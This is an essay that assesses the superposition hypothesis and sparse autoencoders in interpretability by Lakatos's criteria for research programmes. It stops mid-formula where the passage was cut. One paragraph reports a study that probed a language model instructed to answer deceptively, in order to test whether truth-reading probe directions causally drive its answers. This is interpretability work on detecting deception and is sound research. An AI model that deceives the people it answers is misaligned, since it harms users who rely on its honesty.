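# How the superposition hypothesis absorbed its anomalies: a Lakatosian assessment

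## Superposition, features and sparse autoencoders

The superposition hypothesis holds that an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping directions. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internals. Researchers in the field were using the term by 2020, and a toy model published in 2022 gave the hypothesis a precise form. The hypothesis then became the main argument for studying language models with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into simpler parts. Several later observations fitted the early form of the hypothesis badly. Some researchers responded by revising the assumptions around it, and others counted the observations against it.

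### Activations, features and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each image or each token (a word or piece of a word). An activation with 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Between layers, the network multiplies the activation by matrices of learned numbers, called weights. Some layers also apply a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because this function acts on each coordinate separately, it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions in the space. Researchers call the individual coordinates in such a layer neurons.

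A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". Researchers have never agreed on what counts as one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions. Counting every function of the input is too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify as well as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand leaves out any that a network has learned but people have not discovered. They wrote with a third definition in mind, that a feature is a property a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and they conceded that it is slightly circular. Four years later, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) still listed single neurons, directions in activation space and the nodes of circuits among what interpretability researchers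 call features.

The best-known support for the idea that features correspond to directions comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a more recent example in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, and passed all three through a vision network. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activations for the third. Across ten further examples, the effect held in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels, so the additivity comes from the network's processing.

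Sometimes a direction is a single neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes one neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

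*Zoom In* also contains an early use of the word "superposition" for a possible cause of polysemantic neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars and little else. In the next layer, the weights spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. The essay's explanation was that this saves the network a neuron, and that later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

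### The additive model and interference

The standard way to make this precise is the additive model. Suppose a layer has m dimensions and the network represents n features. Feature i has a strength fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction wᵢ, which is a fixed vector in the activation space. The activation h is then the sum

h = Σ fᵢwᵢ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real activations approximately have this form, with each strength given by some property of the input. Superposition is the further claim that n is larger than m.

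A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Once n exceeds m, some of the directions must overlap, and overlap has a cost. To read feature i from the activation, the obvious method is to measure how far h points along wᵢ, which means taking the inner product of the two:

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ, with the sum running over every j other than i.

The first term is the signal, and the remaining sum is the interference, which is the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with its own. A feature j contributes to the interference only if ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ and fⱼ are both nonzero. A network can therefore keep interference low by choosing nearly perpendicular directions or by giving overlapping directions to features that are rarely active.

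A space of m dimensions holds only m perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. By the Welch bound, a classical result, at least one pair among n directions of length one must have an inner product of size √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is 0.03, an angle of about 88 degrees. But small overlaps add up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its applications, gives a minimum of n(n − m)/m for the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs.

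*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder (any function that takes the activation and returns estimates of the features' strengths) must recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. The second condition rules out cases where directions overlap so badly that no feature can be recovered. The paper measures recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and an R² of 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

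Polysemantic neurons do not establish superposition in this sense. Shi and colleagues give a two-dimensional counterexample. If two features lie along the two neuron axes and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere. Bricken and colleagues trained models with only one neuron active at a time, which eliminates superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They traced this to the training objective, since a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss even without superposition. For example, a model might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, no two of which ever occur together and each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of them,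 the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition, with two features and one dimension, is simple enough to work out by hand. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features have opposite directions, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as max(h, 0) and f₂ as max(−h, 0).

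| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU estimates of f₁, f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 (correct) |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 (correct) |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 (correct) |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 (both wrong) |

The decoder fails only when both features are active and cancel out. Its mean squared error on each feature is therefore p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), which gives

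R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.01 this is about 0.99, and one dimension carries two features almost without loss. At p = 0.4 it is 0.33.

A linear decoder, by contrast, can only rescale h and add a constant. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is exactly one half whatever the value of p. Making the features rarer does not help, because a linear decoder cannot discard the negative values of h that come from the other feature. Shi and colleagues point out that a poor score from a linear readout therefore does not show that a feature is absent.

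The network could instead store f₁ perfectly and drop f₂, with a decoder that always outputs f₂'s average. The total error would then be p(1 − p), compared with 2p² for the shared code. Sharing therefore reduces the error only when p is below 1/3, so it helps when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. At p = 0.01, sharing cuts the error about fiftyfold, from 0.0099 to 0.0002. At p = 0.4, it raises the error from 0.24 to 0.32.

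### The 2022 toy model

The arithmetic shows that a shared code can be better, but leaves open whether training produces one. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, set out to demonstrate that it does, using a network small enough to inspect completely.

Their inputs were synthetic lists of n features. Each feature was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the list x into a smaller number of dimensions, h = Wx, and then tried to rebuild it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, the same matrix serves for writing and reading, and b is a learned offset for each feature. Training minimised

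L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. It stands in for the fact that some properties matter more than others to a real task. For comparison they trained the same network without the ReLU.

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented the four most important as two pairs of opposites, each using the one-dimensional code described above. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as a pentagon. Runs with 20 features in five dimensions followed the same pattern. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only as sparsity rose further. The network without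 a ReLU represented only the five most important features at every level of sparsity, and they never shared dimensions.

The loss explains the pattern. For the linear network, it behaves like the sum of two terms, a benefit from representing each feature and a penalty for every overlapping pair, and the penalty always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With a ReLU, when a single feature is active, any negative interference it causes in the readings of the others is set to zero and adds nothing to the loss. A negative offset b also removes small positive interference, though it shrinks the true signal a little. The remaining loss comes mostly from several features being active together, which sparsity makes rare. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyzed a close relative of this network mathematically, with an odd power function in place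 of the ReLU. It found that removing the nonlinearity and forbidding overlap leave a best achievable loss of the same order, which fits the 2022 account of why nonlinearity and overlap go together.

The usual summary of the toy model is that sparse features share dimensions while frequent, important ones get their own. Most of the experiments gave all features in a network the same sparsity, so the claim about frequency rests largely on comparisons between networks. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues started with five equally sparse features arranged in a pentagon and varied the sparsity of one. As they made it more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions and the network dropped the rare feature.

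*Toy Models of Superposition* concludes that superposition is the "ground truth" in its toy network, rather than just a convenient description, because the experimenters supplied the features and could read their directions off W. For real networks, the paper says it is "very unclear what to generalize", since researchers have no list of the features in a language model.

### Sparse autoencoders

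The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover a model's features from its activations alone. If superposition holds, each activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a set much larger than the number of dimensions. Finding such a set from examples is an old problem in mathematics and neuroscience, known as dictionary learning or sparse coding, and an SAE is a simple approximate method for it. SAEs also rely on assumptions that are not part of the superposition hypothesis, for instance that each feature occupies a single direction.

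An SAE works on one activation x at a time, in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used:

1. The encoder computes one number for each unit, called a latent: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ). The vector eᵢ and the offset cᵢ are learned. The ReLU sets a latent to zero unless x points far enough along eᵢ.
2. The result is a long list of latents, most of them zero. Which ones are active, and how strongly, is the SAE's description of x.
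3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = a + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ. Each latent has its own learned direction dᵢ, the offset a is shared by all inputs, and the directions together form the dictionary. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.
4. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The decoder's formula is the additive model with latents in place of features. Accurate reconstruction, which lowers the squared error, is easiest with many active latents, but the penalty favours few and weak ones. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction to match, without changing the reconstruction. The same encoder, dictionary and two-part loss are still in use, for example in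 *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

The researcher also chooses the width of the dictionary, which is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons with widths from 512 to 131,072, using eight billion activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, with about one million, four million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Both teams call the latents "features", but a separate word is useful because a latent is a product of training at a chosen width and may or may not match a feature of the network.

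Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to stronger methods of dictionary learning partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because it is weaker. A stronger method might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot extract, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary network layer and should be able to extract about the same information. They also noted that training uses only the activations, not what the network does with them afterwards, so a latent's effects on the output can serve as an independent check.

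### What a claim about a feature asserts

"The network has a feature for truth" can mean at least three things: that truth is readable from the network, that somebody has identified its direction, or that the network uses it. Each claim needs different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, but these three are enough for most purposes.

A property is readable if some decoder can predict it from the activation. The usual test is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates fitted to labelled examples. Even the weak claim that a property is readable needs controls, because a probe for a grammatical property can score well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard remedy of giving word types random labels and measuring how well a probe learns them.

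Identifying the direction means finding wᵢ itself, up to its length and sign. A good probe may not point along wᵢ, because if another feature's direction overlaps with it, the most accurate readout tilts away from that direction to avoid interference. Good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary contains wᵢ either, since different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. The experimenters could look up the directions in W in the toy model, but in a trained language model an SAE provides only candidates.

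The claim that a model uses a direction is causal, so testing it requires an intervention: removing the direction from the activation (ablation) or adding it (steering) and watching the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a perfectly readable property may have no causal connection to what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between readability and causal effect for a probe that reads "true" or "false" from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE by alignment with the probe and, separately, by the sensitivity of the model's answer to them. Only two latents appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending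 on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When they chose the latents on one half of the data and tested on the other, the contrast shrank to 12 per cent against 8.5. The order of the groups held, but the study covers one probe at one layer of one model, so it establishes the size of the gap only for that setting.

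*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting a probe's direction does not remove the information the probe was reading, so an unchanged output does not show that the network can do without that information. The paper suggests fitting a new probe to the altered activations to check whether the information is still there.

For SAE latents such as the one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues asked whether the concept is reliably present in the text when the latent is active, and separately whether changing the latent changes the model's output in a relevant way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, includes both requirements in its definition of a feature as a structure in activation space that is predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Under that definition, a readable direction that plays no part in the network's computation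 is not a feature. The 2022 working definitions include no causal test.

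## Lakatos's criteria for progressive and degenerating research programmes

Every test of the superposition hypothesis depends on assumptions outside it, for example that an SAE can find a network's features. When a result is unexpected, researchers can blame the hypothesis or one of these assumptions. Scientists in every field face this choice, and Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed criteria for telling a reasonable choice from an evasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his method as a radical revision of the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science.

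### The Duhem–Quine problem

Suppose a hypothesis H gives a prediction O only in combination with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₖ:

(H and A₁ and … and Aₖ) implies O.

If O turns out to be false, all that follows is that the combination contains at least one false member:

not-H or not-A₁ or … or not-Aₖ.

It does not follow logically that H is the false assumption. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

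Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, gives the example of a theory which implies that a thread breaks when it carries more than a certain weight. An experimenter hangs two pounds on a thread whose limit is one pound, and it does not break. The theory may be false, but there may also be a magnet hidden in the ceiling, the thread may have grown stronger by getting wet, the scales may be faulty, or the assistant who watched the thread may have misreported what happened. This list is never complete, because most theories also assume that nothing else is interfering. This assumption is called the *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause. Lakatos argued that because of this clause even Newton's theory of gravitation, taken by itself, may forbid no observation.

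Popper wanted scientists to state in advance which observations would make them give up a theory. Lakatos replied that good scientists often keep a theory despite contrary evidence and are right to do so. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was common knowledge that it could not properly explain the Moon's motion.

Lakatos distinguished two versions of the Duhem–Quine thesis. He accepted the weak version, that an experiment cannot single out one assumption as the false one, but rejected the strong version, that no rational rule exists for choosing which assumption to replace. Agreement with known facts is not enough for such a rule, because it is too easy to achieve. In *The Case of Early Copernicanism*, Vincenzo Crupi (2025) points out that with suitable auxiliary assumptions scientists can derive any set of established findings from virtually any theory, and that supporters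 of a rival theory can do the same.

### Hard cores and protective belts

Lakatos set out his criteria in a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. They apply to a whole research programme, which is a series of theories that share basic claims and a plan of work. The basic claims form the programme's hard core, which its researchers agree not to give up. In Newton's programme, the hard core consisted of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the number of planets or the bending of light in the atmosphere. When a prediction fails, researchers change these assumptions. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic.

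The core of a programme is safe from refutation only because its researchers have decided to protect it, and they can reverse that decision. Lakatos thought they might have to abandon the core if the programme stopped predicting new facts.

A programme also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for building and improving the belt. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving around a fixed Sun. His own third law ruled this out, so he let the Sun and the planet both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, let the balls spin, and allowed the planets to pull on one another. Most of these steps followed from the plan, without awkward observations to prompt them. Newton also knew the early versions were false. Lakatos called a version a "model" if its author expects to replace it and knows roughly how.

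Scientists do not always write down the core of their research programme, so historians often have to reconstruct it with hindsight. The chemist William Prout, for example, never spelled out the programme that Lakatos named after him. Its core was the claim that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers.

### Progressive, degenerating and ad hoc revisions

Lakatos judged series of theories in which each theory revises the one before to deal with an anomaly, while keeping that theory's successes. A series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts something its predecessor did not. It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these new predictions. Lakatos called a series progressive if it met both conditions and degenerating if it failed either. He required every revision to add a new prediction, but he required confirmation only now and then.

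Taken literally, Lakatos's criterion makes a revision degenerating if nobody has yet tested its new prediction. It is clearer to call such a revision theoretically progressive and reserve "degenerating" for revisions that only accommodate known findings.

Scientists have long used "ad hoc" to disparage patches to a theory. Lakatos distinguished three faults a patch can have and numbered them.

- **Ad hoc₁:** the revision has no new consequences. Somebody could save the theory about threads by declaring that the unbroken one was a "superthread" and that superthreads never break. This removes the contradiction but predicts nothing.
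- **Ad hoc₂:** the revision has new consequences, but observation has confirmed none of them. Lakatos's example is the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction, the idea that objects shrink slightly in the direction in which they move through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists introduced it to explain why the Michelson–Morley experiment had detected no motion of the Earth through the ether.
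- **Ad hoc₃:** the revision does not come from the programme's positive heuristic, even if its predictions succeed. Max Planck disliked his own first formula of 1900 for the radiation of hot bodies, which he considered arbitrary. Lakatos thought he was right to.

Lakatos required that a revision fit the programme's positive heuristic. Without this requirement, Newton's followers could have added an unrelated claim about a liquid's boiling point, confirmed it, and counted the result as progress in the theory of gravitation. Philosophers call this problem the tacking paradox. Lakatos admitted that excluding such cases requires judging how closely the parts of a theory belong together, which is less objective than checking whether a prediction came true.

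### What counts as a new fact

These criteria depend on which predicted facts count as new. In his 1970 essay, Lakatos included facts that were unknown when scientists proposed the theory, and facts that earlier theories had made improbable or ruled out. The return of Halley's comet is a clear example, because Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict it decades in advance.

On this temporal account, how much a fact supports a theory depends on when someone observed it. Lakatos and his colleague Elie Zahar encountered this problem when they applied the criteria to Copernicus. The phases of Venus were a new prediction of his Sun-centred system, but nobody saw them until more than sixty years after he published it. Until then, on the temporal account, his programme had no confirmed new facts.

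Zahar proposed instead that a fact is new for a theory if it played no part in building the theory. Philosophers now call this use-novelty, and according to *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, it replaced the temporal account. It allows old facts to support a theory. For example, a planet outside the Earth's orbit appears to move backwards for a while each time the Earth overtakes it. If the Earth goes around the Sun in time T and the planet in a longer time P, the interval t between these episodes satisfies

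1/t = 1/T − 1/P.

The right-hand side is less than 1/T, so t must be longer than a year. For Mars, P is 1.88 years and t is 2.14 years. Astronomers had known for centuries that the intervals were longer than a year, so Copernicus gets no credit for them on the temporal account. He does on Zahar's account, because the result follows from the basic arrangement of the orbits. Ptolemy reproduced facts of this kind by adjusting the parameters of his Earth-centred system.

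Nobody can build an unknown fact into a theory, so any fact that counts as new on the temporal account also counts as new on Zahar's. The two accounts disagree only about facts that were already known.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes several objections to use-novelty. Zahar conflated the idea that a fact lay outside the problem a theory was meant to solve with the idea that the theorist did not use the fact to build the theory. These are different because a scientist may hope to explain a fact without building it in. Jarrett Leplin and others objected that the strength of the evidence should not depend on what a theorist knew or intended. John Worrall avoids this objection by making the test whether the theory needed the fact to fix something it had left open, such as the value of a parameter. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*,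 he denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

Patrick Maher's coin example is the best-known argument that it can matter whether a prediction is made before the result is known. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about toss 100, and Maher explains this by arguing that the run of successes is evidence of a reliable method. Worrall replies that Maher's analysis shows no scientifically significant way in which timing counts.

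Facts used to build a theory can still be evidence for it. In Colin Howson's counterexample, an urn contains an unknown share of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and estimates the share from the results. The draws produce the estimate and also strongly support it, because there is good independent reason to trust the model of the draws and only the share has to be estimated. Without such a reason, a theory's good fit to the data that shaped it is only weak evidence that the theory is true.

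### Neptune and Vulcan

Two episodes from nineteenth-century astronomy show how the criteria apply. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated with Newton's theory. The calculation relied on the laws of motion and gravitation and on an assumption about which bodies were pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each kept the laws but changed the assumption, adding an unseen planet and calculating its position from Uranus's deviations. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where Le Verrier had predicted.

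Neptune's presence where Adams and Le Verrier predicted it was new evidence on both the temporal account and Zahar's. The errors in Uranus's path were not new evidence, because the two men had used them in the calculation.

In 1859, Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, was moving around the Sun faster than Newton's theory allowed. The excess was 38 arcseconds per century by his estimate and 43 by later ones (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Observers looked for it for decades, against the Sun's disc and during eclipses, but never confirmed a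 sighting. In 1915, Albert Einstein derived the excess 43 arcseconds from general relativity, his replacement for Newton's theory of gravitation, without any extra planet.

The Neptune and Vulcan proposals had the same form, and both predicted something astronomers could look for. In 1859, nobody could have told from that form that Vulcan would fail where Neptune had succeeded. The discovery of Neptune made the Newtonian programme empirically progressive, but Vulcan was never found, so that revision was ad hoc₂.

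Lakatos imagined a physicist who keeps defending Newton's theory with new hypotheses. The physicist first proposes an unseen planet to explain an unexpected orbit. When no telescope can find the planet, the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each suggestion is theoretically progressive because it predicts something new, and confirming any of them would have been a triumph for Newton. If they all fail, the episode is forgotten in old journals, so a physicist can easily keep making new predictions if nobody counts the failures.

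Astronomers kept Newton's theory when they failed to find Vulcan. As Lakatos notes, Mercury's perihelion remained one unsolved difficulty among many until Einstein's theory explained it better. The anomaly was already known by 1915, so it gave Einstein's theory no support on the temporal account, but it gave strong support on Worrall's account because the theory had no free parameter that Einstein could have adjusted to fit Mercury.

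### Four questions about an anomaly

An observation is an anomaly only if somebody had reason to expect something else. Judging how a programme dealt with an anomaly therefore requires answering four questions: what was expected, what was observed, what the programme's members changed, and whether the change led to anything new. The table answers these questions for the two planets.

| Question | Neptune | Vulcan |
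|---|---|---|
| What did the core and the auxiliary assumptions of the time predict? | Uranus follows the path calculated from Newton's laws and the known planets | Mercury's perihelion moves at the rate calculated in the same way |
| What did researchers observe? | Uranus strayed from the path | The perihelion moved 38 arcseconds per century too fast |
| Which assumption did they change? | That no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus | That there was no unknown matter inside Mercury's orbit |
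| What new prediction followed, and with what result? | A planet at a calculated position, which Galle found | One or more bodies near the Sun, which nobody found |

The answer about the changed assumption shows whether the core survived. Le Verrier left it alone in both cases, while Einstein replaced it.

A successful new prediction also counts for more if it could easily have failed. Lakatos cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who noticed that better experiments make theories harder to confirm in physics and easier to confirm in psychology. A physical theory often predicts a particular number, and a more precise measurement is more likely to reveal an error in that prediction. Many psychological theories predict only that two groups will differ. With enough data almost any two groups do, so a larger experiment is more likely to "confirm" the theory whether or not it is true.

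### Theories and interpretive lenses

An interpretive lens guides research and describes results but rules out no observation, whereas a theory rules out some. By Lakatos's argument, a hard core alone rules out none, so even Newton's would count as a lens if judged without its auxiliary assumptions. The difference depends on when people choose those assumptions. Supporters of a theory commit to some of them before the results arrive, so a result can contradict the hard core and those assumptions together, while users of a lens choose whichever assumptions fit afterwards.

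Any ordinary repeating curve is a sum of sine waves. A doctor who breaks heartbeat recordings down this way may learn a lot from them, but no recording could show that the method was mistaken. Similarly, no activation could contradict the additive model if nothing restricts it, because a sum of m independent directions, with strengths of any size, can equal any activation of m numbers. The narrower claim that a fixed set of directions is enough, with only a few active at a time, could turn out to be false.

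A lens can be valuable and can later become a theory. Popper's example was atomism, which guided research long before anyone could test it. A theory can also become a lens, if its supporters answer each failed prediction with an ad hoc₁ revision until it makes no predictions that could fail. Whether superposition is a theory or a lens therefore depends on how researchers have revised it.

### The objections of Feyerabend and Laudan

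Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's criteria have practical force only with a time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so without a limit its members never have to abandon it. Since Lakatos set no limit, Feyerabend called his standards "verbal ornaments". Lakatos's own examples give the objection some support. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades before it pulled ahead in 1905 by explaining Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid.

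Lakatos accepted that there is no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme, but answered that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising scientists what to do. It can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, just as it can be rational to play a risky game, but it is irrational to deny the programme's poor record. The appraisal is retrospective, because an experiment looks decisive only in hindsight. It is also comparative, because scientists are justified in dropping a programme only when a rival explains its successes and predicts more.

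Lakatos also thought that journals should refuse most papers from a degenerating programme and that foundations should refuse to fund it. This brings the difficulty back, because editors and funders have to decide at a particular time. Feyerabend's objection is therefore strong against using the criteria to decide when to abandon a programme, but much weaker against using them to assess its record so far. By 1900 the Vulcan hypothesis had a poor record, and a later discovery would not have changed its record up to that date.

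The American philosopher Larry Laudan offered an alternative in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), in which a research tradition progresses by solving problems. A tradition does better the more empirical problems it solves and the more important they are, and worse the more anomalies and conceptual problems it creates, such as contradictions or unclear terms. Explaining a known fact counts as solving a problem, even if no new prediction follows. Laudan's traditions can also change their central claims over time, so they have no permanent hard core. He separated accepting a tradition, which should depend on how much it has solved so far, from pursuing one, which can be reasonable if it is progressing quickly. This distinction gives scientists some of the advice that Feyerabend found missing in Lakatos.

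The weakness of Laudan's scheme is that it requires counting problems, and there is no agreed way to tell one problem from two or to weigh a large problem against several small ones. A revision that explains a known anomaly and predicts nothing new is degenerating by Lakatos's criteria, but Laudan would count it as progress if it creates no worse problems elsewhere. Laudan would, however, count the lack of an agreed definition of "feature" directly against superposition, while for Lakatos it matters only if it stops researchers from deriving predictions that could fail.

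## The core claim of superposition and its auxiliary assumptions

Superposition researchers never divided their claims into a hard core and auxiliary assumptions, but a reader can reconstruct that division from their papers. Those from 2022 onwards fit a core claim that neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions, using overlapping directions that add up. This combines the claim that features outnumber dimensions with the claim that an activation is a sum of feature directions, and either could be false while the other is true.

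### The core in the programme's own papers

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues ranked properties of representations by strictness. A representation is decomposable if it consists of features whose meanings do not depend on one another's values. It is linear if it also fits the additive model, with one direction for each feature. A linear representation exhibits superposition if the matrix WᵀW is not invertible. WᵀW is never invertible when n features share fewer than n dimensions, because it then has n rows but a rank below n. Elhage and colleagues expected decomposability and linearity to be widespread, but thought networks avoid superposition only some of the time.

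They had separate reasons for the two claims. Additivity suits the way networks compute, since a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in a single step if the feature has a direction. The claim about number rests on the observation that language models contain information about little-known people, presumably more people than the models have neurons.

Later papers kept both claims. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues inferred from the superposition hypothesis that a layer should have more feature directions than neurons. They took no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues based their work on the linear representation hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis, which builds on it. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) also describes a layer as representing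 its features by a weighted sum of vectors.

The claim about number needs a rule for counting features. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience with 16 stimuli, four shapes in each of four colours. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour. If the features are the shapes and colours, there are eight perpendicular directions and no superposition. If the features are "red triangle" and the other 15 combinations, there are 16 directions in eight dimensions, and "red triangle" overlaps with "red square". As long as only one stimulus appears at a time, a ReLU decoder can recover all 16 perfectly by adding the two relevant neurons and subtracting 1. Whether the layer is in superposition therefore depends on which list of features is used. The working definition from 2022 counts something as a feature if a large enough network would represent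 it with a dedicated neuron. That could settle such cases in principle, but only for someone who had trained the larger network.

### What would have counted against the core

Elhage and colleagues gave one condition under which the superposition hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed", namely that neural networks cannot represent more features than they have neurons. Their own toy network then showed that networks can, so this condition could no longer be used to reject the hypothesis. The open question was what trained language models actually do. Elhage and colleagues named no observation of a language model that would refute superposition, and their list of open questions includes whether a statistical test for it exists.

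*Toy Models of Superposition* argued that its toy model applies to real networks mainly on the grounds that it agreed with known facts. For example, InceptionV1 has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which the paper attributed to high-level features being rarer than low-level ones. Researchers already knew these facts, so none of them is new on the temporal account. The paper also made a riskier prediction, that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. These models run only some blocks of neurons on each token, so they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

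The additive claim had a clearer failure condition. Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that if representations were not additive, researchers would be "back to the drawing board". By contrast, most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. This is the best evidence that additivity belongs to the core and one-dimensionality does not. It is weaker evidence, though, because Olah wrote after multidimensional features had been reported in language models, and in response to that report.

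There was also a way to protect additivity from almost any result. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues noted that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". In an appendix, they describe a nonlinear code that packs two numbers x and y, each at least 0 and less than 1, into a single number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

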